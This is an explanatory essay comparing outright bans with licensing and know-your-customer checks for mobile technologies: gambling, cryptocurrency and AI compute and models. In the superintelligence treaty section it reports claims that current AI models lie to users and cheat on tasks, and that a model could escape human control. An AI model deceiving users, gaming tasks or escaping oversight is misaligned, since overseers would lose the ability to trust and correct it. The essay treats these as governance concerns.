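# Bans or licences: which better contains a technology that can cross borders

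## What bans, licences and customer checks do, and how containment is measured

Technology containment is a government's attempt to limit the use of a technology or the harm from its use. Governments have tried to contain strong encryption, online gambling and cryptocurrency, and they now apply controls to the chips and models behind artificial intelligence (AI). These are all mobile technologies, which can easily leave a jurisdiction because people can copy them, ship them or use them remotely. A rule against them in one country may end an activity or only move it elsewhere.

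A government can ban the technology, or it can license suppliers and require them to check who their customers are. Supporters of the two approaches disagree partly about how well enforcement works and partly, often without noticing, about what counts as containment.

### The instruments

An *outright ban* forbids supplying or using a technology and allows no permits. A *licensing regime* forbids the activity unless an authority gives a particular applicant permission, and the authority can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. Licences can have other names. The American *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, counts permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licences, and its definition of licensing covers refusing, suspending and revoking a licence as well as granting one.

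Writing about German sports betting in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 19 March 2026*, Emiliou (2026) advised the European Union's highest court that a licence can limit harm at several stages. Before a bookmaker opens, the authority can examine where its money comes from and whether its games are secure. Once open, the bookmaker has to keep to limits on its product. German law required licensees to cap each player's stakes at, in principle, €1,000 a month, check identities to shut out minors and barred players, and offer no bets on small events within a match, such as which player commits the first foul. The authority can also keep inspecting licensees, because it knows who they are.

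A *know-your-customer (KYC) duty* obliges a supplier to establish who its customers are, screen them and report suspicious ones. It often accompanies a licence, but a legislature can also impose it on sellers who need no licence. The model comes from banking, where the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards against money laundering. Under *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart (CFATF), a bank that suspects money laundering or terrorist financing should normally identify the customer and the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the account) and verify both identities, even where an exemption would otherwise apply. FATF (2026) also describes a "Travel Rule" for cryptocurrency firms, which obliges them to collect details of the sender and the recipient and pass these along with each transfer.

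Customer checks need a firm to carry them out, and there is none when a person downloads a free program from a public site. The checks therefore depend on a *control point*, a stage of supply with few firms or visible goods, where an authority can enforce a rule. Banks, currency exchanges and chip makers are the usual examples.

### From prohibition to permission

How strict a rule is in practice depends on how many permits the authority grants and how often it punishes people who go without one. If nobody enforces a ban, the activity is in effect permitted. A licensing requirement works as a ban if the authority never grants a licence. A policy called *presumption of denial* comes close to this, because officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them.

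Germany's licensing regime for sports betting was in effect an eight-year ban for firms that waited for a licence. The country's 2012 gaming treaty offered up to 20 licences to private firms, and the authorities invited bids that August. Disappointed bidders sued. In June 2015 a court in Wiesbaden ordered the authorities to hold back the licences, and in 2016 it ruled that the selection had lacked transparency. Tipico, a Maltese bookmaker that the court found had met every condition, got its German licence only in October 2020, under new rules without a cap.

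The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sebat Ince* (2016) judgment arose from this gap. Bavarian prosecutors had charged a woman with taking bets, through a machine in a sports bar, for a bookmaker licensed in Austria. The new treaty was in force for part of the time she did so, but no private operator held a German permit. The court ruled that Germany could not punish her for lacking a permit if the old state monopoly, which German courts had already found unlawful, had "persisted in practice" despite the new procedure.

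Tipico had held a Maltese licence since 2005 and took bets from Germans through a German-language website the whole time, without waiting for a German licence. One customer sued for the €3,719.26 he had lost there between 2013 and October 2020. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-530/24* (2026), Emiliou thought that a firm in this position may have to repay such losses. He would make an exception if flaws in the procedure had kept the firm from a licence and the authorities had in effect permitted it to operate, by assuring it that they would not enforce the licence requirement in the meantime.

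Cryptocurrency laws are also hard to classify as bans or licences in many more countries. In FATF's 2026 survey, which relies on governments' own reports, 95 of 130 jurisdictions required cryptocurrency firms to obtain a licence or register, but 19 of them had not yet licensed or registered any. Some of the 19 may have new laws or no applicants, so 19 is an upper limit on the number of disguised bans. Of the 21 jurisdictions that ban such firms entirely, 16 reported acting against illegal operators. Another 12 ban only part of the business. Partial bans often forbid payment in cryptocurrency but leave people some room to trade it or hold it as an investment.

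Enforcement can also vary within a country. In May 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining, the energy-intensive computation that secures Bitcoin and similar currencies. George, Han and Salvo (2026) found in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* that electricity use then fell in three of the four main mining provinces, but not in Sichuan. They suggest that miners there may have continued in secret, using power from small off-grid dams, and note that the provincial government was more lenient at first.

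### Three ways to cross a border

A technology can travel as information, as equipment or as a service, and each calls for a different kind of enforcement.

Information crosses borders most easily. An encryption program is a mathematical method written in code, and once somebody abroad has a copy, no domestic rule can undo that. The same is true of an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Copying costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

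Equipment moves more slowly and can be traced. George and colleagues found in customs records that after the Chinese ban, China's exports of mining machines to other mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar products such as scanners and keyboards. Equipment can also escape a policy by being put to another use. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, abandoned mining in September 2022, its miners switched their graphics processors to other currencies, which undid about 30% of the energy saving. Bitcoin machines could not be repurposed this way because they do only one job. Officials can count AI chips at a port, but, like graphics processors, the chips can serve many purposes.

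A supplier can stay in one country while customers in another use its service. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) considered the case of a player in Germany who lost money on Maltese-licensed gambling sites between 2019 and 2021, when German law prohibited most online games of chance. Only data and money crossed the border. *Compute*, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models, can be supplied in the same way, because customers can rent it from a data centre in another country. George and colleagues think AI data centres are harder to move than mining farms, but point out that cloud firms can route work among facilities worldwide.

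Most of the technologies in question travel in more than one of these forms.

| | As information | As equipment | As a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Programs and published methods | Ordinary phones and computers | Messaging services run from abroad |
| Cryptocurrency | Open software and the shared ledger | Mining machines | Exchanges |
| Online gambling | Little | Little | Betting and casino sites |
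| AI chips | Designs, of little use without a factory | Chips and servers | Rented compute |
| AI models | Open-weight models | Only the chips that run them | Models on the developer's own servers |

Gambling comes closest to a pure service and encryption to pure information. An AI model can suddenly change from a service to information. A developer that keeps a *frontier* model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on its own servers can refuse customers, but it permanently loses that power if it publishes the model's parameters.

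The technology can also enter a country from abroad. *Foreign availability* means that a comparable product exists outside the controlling state's jurisdiction. Where it is high, a government can control its own suppliers perfectly and the technology can still be used at home.

### Measuring containment

Gambling regulators use the *channelisation rate*, the share of all activity in a market that takes place with licensed suppliers:

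channelisation rate = activity with licensed suppliers ÷ all activity

*Illegal online gambling*, from Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, applies the idea to website visits and time spent on sites, which may not match the money people lose there. The rate also does not reflect the size of the market. It is 90% whether 90 of 100 units are supervised or 900 of 1,000. Under an outright ban the rate is zero by definition, whether the ban has eliminated the activity or changed nothing, so the rate alone cannot be used to compare a ban with a licence.

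The *leakage rate* is the rise in an activity elsewhere that a rule causes, divided by the fall at home:

leakage rate = rise elsewhere ÷ fall at home

Climate policy uses the same ratio. IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them. George and colleagues calculated the equivalent rate for electricity use under the Chinese mining ban by comparing mining regions with other regions before and after it. Monthly use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American states, so the rate was (419 × 5) ÷ (1,692 × 4), or 31%. Combined use in the two countries therefore fell by a little over two-thirds of the Chinese cut. For electricity from fossil fuels, the rate was 37%. A rate above 100% would mean that a rule had increased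 the activity overall.

Hidden activity at home makes this calculation understate the leakage rate. Suppose official figures show a fall of 50 units at home and a rise of 15 abroad, a leakage rate of 30%. If 20 of the 50 units continued in secret, the true fall was 30 and the true rate is 50%.

Two plainer quantities fill in what the rates leave out. Total use is all the activity that remains, supervised or not. Total harm follows from an identity that Caulkins (2002), in *Law Enforcement's Role in a Harm Reduction Regime*, set out for drug policy:

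total harm = total use × average harm per unit of use

If a crackdown cuts use by 10% but makes each remaining unit 20% more harmful, total harm rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). It rises by the same amount if a lenient policy makes each unit 10% less harmful but increases use by 20%. Caulkins also adds the cost of enforcement and the damage enforcement does to the total.

Harm can rise even as the number of users falls. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, cited American figures in which cocaine-related emergency-room cases climbed steeply while the number of people who reported using the drug fell. Casual users had stopped, but heavy users, who make up most of the hospital cases, had not.

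Drug policy is an imperfect guide because Caulkins doesn't count the benefits of use, arguing that they come from illegal acts and that few policy makers would want to include them. Leaving out benefits is much harder to defend for encryption or AI, where most use is lawful and valuable, and a ban destroys those benefits along with the harm.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Before any rule, a market has 100 units of activity. A ban leaves 30 units, all unsupervised. A licensing regime leaves the total at 100, of which 90 are supervised and 10 are not. Let *u* be the harm from one unsupervised unit and *s* the harm from one supervised unit. Total harm is then 30*u* under the ban and 10*u* + 90*s* under the licence, and the ban does less harm if

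30*u* < 10*u* + 90*s*, which means *s* ÷ *u* > 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%.

If supervision removes nine-tenths of the harm from a unit, the licence is better, with total harm of 19*u* against 30*u* under the ban. If it removes only half, total harm under the licence is 55*u* and the ban is better.

The ban does better on total use, with 30 units against 100 under the licence, but the licence does better on channelisation, with 90% against zero. Two people who agree on every fact about the market will therefore rank the instruments in opposite orders if one takes "contain" to mean less use and the other takes it to mean more supervised use. Total harm gives them a common scale only if they can put a value on *s* ÷ *u*.

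The 22% threshold also depends on the assumption that none of the 70 units removed by the ban reappeared abroad. If they leak at the Chinese mining rate of 31%, and each does as much harm there as an unsupervised unit at home, another 21.7 units count against the ban and the threshold rises to about 46%. At full leakage it reaches 100%, and the ban can win only if supervision increases harm. Whether to count the units that move abroad depends on the type of harm. They matter for carbon dioxide, which warms the planet wherever it is emitted, but less for a gambling regulator, which is responsible mainly for its own residents.

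The example also assumes that an unsupervised unit does the same harm under both rules, which favours the ban. The first people to obey a ban are likely to be those who did little harm, as with the casual cocaine users. If each of the 30 units that remain under the ban is 20% more harmful than each of the 10 unsupervised units under the licence, the threshold moves to 29%.

Real values for *s* and *u* are hard to find. Caulkins and Reuter judged the available measures of drug use to be poor and those of harm to be worse, in part because no common unit exists for adding burglaries to cases of child abuse. An average is least informative when a few users could do most of the damage, which is the usual fear about AI. In that case, the comparison depends on whether their use falls among the 30 units that survive a ban, the 10 that escape a licence, or the 90 that are licensed.

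## The case for an outright ban

In the invented market, the licence worked better than the ban only if supervision removed most of the harm from each licensed unit. People who favour prohibition usually reply that supervision removes very little, or that even a single failure would be unacceptable. China's central bank takes this view of cryptocurrency, as does India's government of online games played for money and a campaign launched in 2025 of *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at all mental tasks. Supporters of bans also argue that a flat prohibition is easier to police than a set of conditions, that a licence makes a harmful business respectable and politically stronger, and that a ban some people evade is still better than none.

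### Harm that supervision leaves in place

In *Cryptocurrencies* (2022), a speech to bankers, T Rabi Sankar, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, argued that a private currency does damage even when honest people use it. As more savers hold bitcoin, or stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar), banks attract fewer deposits in rupees. The central bank then has less control over interest rates, inflation and the flow of capital across the border. Checking savers' identities would not prevent this. On Sankar's account, *s* ÷ *u* is close to 1, so a licence achieves almost nothing.

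The case for a ban is weaker because Indians' holdings were, as Sankar conceded, nowhere near significant. Informal data suggested that four in five accounts held less than 10,000 rupees, and a licence with a cap on holdings might have kept them small. Sankar answered that fast growth could make them a concern, and that a regulator would have nobody to act against because Bitcoin has no known management. But a regulator could act against the exchanges that sell Bitcoin, which have owners and bank accounts.

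China's central bank has a narrower reason for rejecting stablecoins. Its governor, Pan Gongsheng, reported a general view among finance officials that stablecoins cannot meet basic requirements such as customer identification "at the moment", according to The Asset's *China upholds e-CNY strategy, cautious on stablecoins*. If that is right, a licence that depends on customer checks would not yet work. A working system of checks would answer this objection, but Sankar's argument would still apply even if the checks were perfect.

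India's case against money games rests on players' losses. According to the Press Information Bureau's *A New Era of Online Gaming Governance* (2026), a government briefing, the games have affected about 450 million people, who lost more than 200 billion rupees. That averages about 444 rupees each, or roughly $5, so the serious losses must fall on a minority of players. A licence with a monthly limit on stakes, like Germany's, seems well suited to that problem.

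Gaurav Pathak, Mohit Yadav and Anush Ganesh, whose study is the subject of the University of Exeter's *"Exploitative" online money gaming in India causing financial, health and social harm*, think gaming companies make most of their money from a minority of players who lose heavily. They allege that some companies spend up to 70% of revenue on promotions meant to hook players, who then lose far more than they received in bonuses. If the companies do depend on heavy losers, a limit strict enough to protect those players would remove most of the profit, and licensees would have a strong incentive to evade it. The companies' accounts could settle the question, since they record what share of revenue comes from the heaviest losers.

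Nobody could undo the harm feared from superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They concede that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but they object to licensing because an authority would have no safe conditions to write into the permit: "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators". They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

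Nobody has measured the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which suggests that most put it lower. A critic could accept the danger and still want only a short pause, during which AI systems would do the research needed to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak for this research, and that stronger ones may be unsafe to rely on. Experiments can test whether current training methods produce obedient systems, and they cite models that lie to users and cheat on tasks as evidence that these methods do not. But no experiment can establish the odds of extinction in advance, and how much risk to accept is a matter of values.

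### Policing a flat prohibition

India's 1867 gambling law made an exception for "games of mere skill". Courts repeatedly held that rummy and fantasy sports involved skill, and companies went to court over one game after another, with different results in different states. The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, passed in August 2025, bans any online game played for money, whether or not it involves skill. Offering one is punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both. Banks may not process the payments, and the government can block the sites.

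China requires banks and internet companies to help enforce its cryptocurrency ban. A notice that eight government departments issued on 6 February 2026, translated in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026), bars banks from opening accounts for cryptocurrency businesses, settling their payments or accepting the coins as collateral. Internet companies may not advertise these businesses or send them traffic, and no business may register a name that contains the word "cryptocurrency". A bank clerk can enforce these rules by recognising a cryptocurrency business, without having to judge how well it is run.

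Under a ban, someone still has to decide what is prohibited. India's new gaming authority decides whether a game is a money game by looking at the stakes, the winnings players expect, the revenue model and whether players can sell in-game items outside the game. It aims to decide within 90 days, and it also registers e-sports and some social games. China also combines its ban with licensing, by letting approved firms issue tokens that represent real-world assets.

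Defenders of the Indian law reply that it is much easier to determine whether a game involves a stake than whether skill predominates. That's true, but a licensing law could use the same test. Comparing court records and enforcement budgets from before and after a ban could show whether prohibition itself saves work.

### Legitimacy and lobbying

In February 2022, India's government proposed a tax on cryptocurrency. Saha reported in *Business Standard* that even a tax raised fears of legitimising it. Sankar gave his speech days later. The Reserve Bank of India worried that, once cryptocurrency seemed legitimate, people would use it for ordinary trade payments and migrants would use it to send money home, in which case a licence would enlarge the market it was meant to contain.

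The invented market left this effect out by holding total activity under the licence at 100 units. Suppose official approval attracts 50 more units, all supervised. Harm under the licence rises to 10*u* + 140*s*, and the ban does better once *s* ÷ *u* exceeds 20 ÷ 140, or about 14%, instead of 22%. Surveys of users before and after licensing could measure the effect.

A legal industry also gains customers and employees whom a later ban would hurt. In India, cryptocurrency had some of this support before it was licensed. Zee Business' *Cryptocurrencies akin to Ponzi schemes, says RBI Deputy Governor T Rabi Sankar* noted that exchanges and investors were arguing for regulation. Sankar disputed the argument that a ban would destroy the savings of people who had already bought coins, replying that the central bank had warned them for nearly a decade and that the government could give them a reasonable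 exit.

This shows an unlicensed industry lobbying to be licensed. It doesn't show licensed firms weakening their conditions afterwards, which is the stronger claim and the outcome a ban is supposed to prevent. Bans don't end the pressure either. Indian gaming companies went to court under the old law, and judges struck down earlier state bans as unconstitutional. Some institutions can also benefit from a ban. China's central bank, which prohibits private cryptocurrency, is promoting a state digital currency, the e-CNY. A study comparing how licence conditions changed in the decades after legalisation with what happened to bans in similar industries would be better evidence than any of these cases.

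Scher and colleagues' treaty requires the United States and China to agree before anyone relaxes a limit, which is meant to protect the treaty from lobbying. The same rule makes limits hard to tighten. The treaty's technical director could tighten one alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

### Leakage and loss of sight

Sankar called it "superficial" to reject a ban because it would be ineffective. He argued that drug trafficking also persists despite being banned, yet few people conclude that governments should license it. He expected the vast majority of investors, who are law-abiding, to stop. A ban still reduces total activity if the leakage rate is below 100%, and the rate for electricity use after China's mining ban was 31%. There is separate evidence on how far the Chinese and Indian bans ended the activity.

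The harder problem is that, as with cocaine, the people who give up first may be those who did little harm. If the main danger is that ordinary savers will abandon the rupee, as Sankar fears, a ban that deters only them is still effective. But if it is money laundering, another of his fears, the ban removes the harmless customers and leaves the criminals.

A partly successful ban is worth much less for superintelligence, because one project anywhere could cause the whole harm even if the ban stopped most of the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

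Under a ban, the authority also loses sight of the activity that continues, because illegal firms hide instead of filing reports and admitting inspectors as licensed firms do. China tries to detect this activity by requiring banks and internet companies to report suspicious activity and having provincial governments monitor websites and flows of money. This can reveal payments that pass through a bank, but probably not direct trades of one coin for another. China's notice on cryptocurrency may also discourage witnesses, because it treats investments that offend public order as legally void and leaves the losses with the investor. A victim of fraud therefore has little to gain by coming forward.

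The draft superintelligence treaty partly accepts the point. It would keep medium-sized AI training legal under supervision, in part so that officials can follow any progress that happens despite the ban.

### What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The idea reached a wider public in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus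 that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement does not include a threshold or a means of enforcement.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
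| Any training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could go on using all of them. Officials could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so the treaty combines a ban on superintelligence with a licensing regime for training below the limit.

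The treaty bans building dangerous models as well as releasing them. A ban on release alone would address misuse by customers, because it would stop a company from selling a dangerous model or publishing its parameters, but the company could still run the model itself. A model that could escape human control would be a danger as soon as the company ran it, and the company could use a model that could automate AI research to find methods that need fewer chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor what finished models were doing, which Scher and colleagues think is much harder than detecting new training. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously require such controls, but models have advanced a great deal since, so a treaty signed now might well need those controls.

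The other bans differ in what they cover. China prohibits new cryptocurrency mining as well as trading, whereas India lets companies build a rummy game and offer it free or by subscription, as long as nobody plays for money.

### How inspectors would verify it

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The owners could keep the chips, but inspectors would check how they were used with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. Officials would track new chips from the factory, and sales to countries outside the treaty would be denied by default.

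Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so small hidden clusters are unpromising. But at the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would cross it in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size. They think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips and probably 10,000. The drafters protect against this gap by setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times larger than the threshold would take those 1,000 chips more than three years.

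That margin shrinks as methods improve. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match today's 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, monitor their employment and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

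Countries could demand inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. But each inspection would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters expect the two countries to rely on their intelligence agencies as well. Enforcement against violators would begin with sanctions and allow sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

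A ban's powers over chips and researchers could serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is largely speculative, but governments could test the claims about detection before signing anything, by hiding computing clusters of known size and sending inspectors to look for them.

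## The case for licensing with customer checks

Under a ban, inspectors have to search for people who are hiding. Supporters of licensing argue that most people would have no reason to hide if they could get a licence, so inspectors would have fewer people to look for. Gambling regulators, bank supervisors and AI governance researchers make versions of this argument. It depends on several claims about how customers and firms behave, some better supported than others.

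### Why customers and firms might cooperate

Supporters of licensing argue that most customers will choose a legal supplier if its product is good enough. Gamblers want to be sure of collecting their winnings, and on a licensed site they can complain to a regulator if they aren't paid. But conditions that protect players also make the product worse for some of them. A German site with a €1,000 limit is of little use to somebody who wants to stake €5,000 a month, though the limit is meant to protect such players.

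Legal supply is more attractive in computing, because few AI developers can afford their own data centres. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) opposed a blanket ban on renting American compute to Chinese customers, partly because a ban would push them to build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere. As long as they rent from an American company, that company can see how much compute they use.

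Firms that operate openly also keep records, often for business reasons. A cloud company, for example, must count chip-hours to bill its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that customers may be able to fake names, addresses and locations, but can hardly alter the billing record of what hardware they used and for how long. After an accident, investigators could use such records to trace an AI system to its developer.

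The threat of losing the licence is supposed to keep firms honest. Suppose a firm would gain *G* by breaking a rule, and the authority has a probability *p* of catching it and withdrawing a licence worth *V*. A firm that cares only about profit will obey if

*p* × *V* > *G*.

If the authority catches one offender in ten, the licence has to be worth more than ten times the gain from cheating.

American banking between 1972 and 1985 is an example of *p* close to zero. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act during that period, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp increase in reports. It also made customers more evasive, and some split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Because the penalty was a fine, the episode is better evidence for enforcement in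 general than for licensing.

Licensees also have a reason to report unlicensed rivals, who avoid the taxes and compliance costs that licensees pay. Under a ban, there are no lawful competitors to report violators. This incentive is less useful in cloud computing, where a provider gains by exposing a rival that skips customer checks but loses revenue by exposing its own largest customer. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, as American law does in banking.

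An authority can also tighten licence conditions as evidence comes in. Egan and Heim contrast rented compute with exported chips. Nobody can recall a chip once it has reached China, and its owner can combine it with others, but a provider can limit or cut off rented access at any time. A developer can do the same with an AI model that stays on its servers.

### Licences for developers

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, Lawfare, 2024) describes three stages at which a government could require a licence: when a company assembles the hardware, when it trains a model and when it deploys one. Anderljung and colleagues had already proposed licences for deployment, and possibly for development, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The authority could license either the company or the activity. Anderljung and colleagues set no numerical threshold, and would reserve licensing for models that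 might cause large-scale harm where other rules seem inadequate.

The deployment licence resembles the approval of a new drug. Before release, the developer would test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as designing biochemical weapons, and whether it reliably does what users and developers intend. Outside experts would examine it too. The results would then determine what the developer could do:

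- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without extra limits.
- If the tests are inconclusive, the developer restricts who can obtain the parameters and watches for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
- If the model has both dangerous and safe uses, the developer checks the identity of users, restricts changes to the model and prohibits some applications.
- If no safeguard can control a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer keeps the model off the market and considers deleting it.

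The developer would carry out a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, because users discover new abilities after release. It would have to continue meeting the standards to keep the licence.

A deployment licence comes too late if someone steals the model or the developer uses it internally before release. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues point to American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which also apply before anything reaches the market. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register, screen staff and admit inspectors.

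In 2023 they thought licensing the models that existed then might be excessive. Models have since become far more capable, which strengthens the case for a licence by their own test, provided regulators can now reliably measure the danger.

### Customer checks on rented compute

Egan and Heim would regulate the companies that rent out compute. In 2023 they cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority held the specialised chips, so compute providers looked like a good control point.

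The scheme would apply to customers whose total compute use reached roughly the amount OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The provider would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask what the compute was for. It would report customers that matched a government list of warning signs, such as unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. The government could order the provider to pause or stop the service.

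Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, who would secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers told them and enforce the rules. They used the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 10²⁶ operations for a training run. They also linked customer checks to developer licences, so that a provider could refuse to supply a large run until the developer had the necessary approval. Providers might need licences themselves, as water and energy companies do in some countries.

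Customer checks are weakest when the customer and the provider are the same company. Google builds data centres for its own models, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their providers. Both sides profit from fast progress, which gives them a reason to hide violations. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to internal use, with outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. A government would then in effect be inspecting the developer directly, and would lose much of the benefit of having a separate company check customers.

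### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total compute and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, or to accredited auditors. The reports would show whether the companies were complying with any limits on supply to restricted customers. A three-month training run could start and finish between reports, so they are better suited to auditing than to stopping a run.

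American legislators are considering government approval for AI models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). The bill's text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without meeting the developer's duties under the act. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

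*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from two progressive members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, combines a ban with a licensing regime. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The department would also have complete access to laboratories' data centres and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology progressed, according to Wilkins (2026), *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

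| Proposal | Regulated party | Trigger | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers | Potential for large-scale harm | Licensing authority |
| Egan and Heim | Compute providers | About the compute used for GPT-4 | Provider, on government orders or if checks are incomplete |
| Heim and colleagues | Compute providers | 10²⁶ operations | Provider, if the developer lacks approval |
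| Hawley's bill | Developers | The most powerful systems | Nobody case by case, but release without compliance is illegal |
| Sanders and Casar | Developers | A definition the department can change | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

None of these bills is law. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderates would support the Sanders bill. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and, according to a Hoover Institution analysis, bars any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

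### A request for a large training run

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days under a scheme that combines developer licences with customer checks and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

1. The provider estimates the size of the job. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Heim and colleagues assume that training uses 34% of that capacity. The total is 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds × 40,000 chips, or about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. (Their own estimate for a run of 10²⁶ is higher, at around 60,000 chips, which implies a slower chip.)

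2. The start-up supplies proof of incorporation and a list of directors. It also names everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. The provider compares these with government registries and sanctions lists.

3. The start-up declares that it intends to train a new model and shows its development licence. The regulator has already examined its security and risk assessment. Without the licence, the provider refuses the job.

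4. The provider looks for warning signs. If it cannot tell where the start-up's money comes from, it reports the case to the Department of Commerce and asks for an explanation. The department can order it to withhold the chips.

5. Once training begins, the provider tracks chip-hours, power use and network traffic without reading the start-up's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this run would reach after about 43 and 68 days. It would cross the threshold after about 85 days, and if the identity checks were still incomplete the provider would have to cut it off.

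6. The provider includes the run in its next report to the government. Before releasing the finished model, the start-up applies for a deployment licence.

A dishonest start-up could divide the work equally among three providers. Each would see about 35% of the threshold, too little for even the first warning. If the start-up used all 40,000 chips at one provider for 30 days and then moved to the next, the rate of use would reveal the scheme. If it rented a third of the chips from each provider at the same time, the providers would have to compare records to notice. Network traffic between their data centres might also reveal the split. Training across separate sites is also less efficient.

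American competition law may restrict companies from comparing customer lists, although Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets them identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by every participating provider could still divide its work among providers in other jurisdictions.

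### Advantages for incumbents

Companies that already have lawyers, safety staff and contacts at the regulator will obtain licences more easily than newcomers. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million per model, it would add 10% to the cost of a $50 million training run but only 1% to that of a $500 million one. Established companies can also influence the standards, and may favour ones they already meet. Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of compute, called for customer checks before Egan and Heim published their scheme. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can increase incumbents' power even when the regulator has enough expertise.

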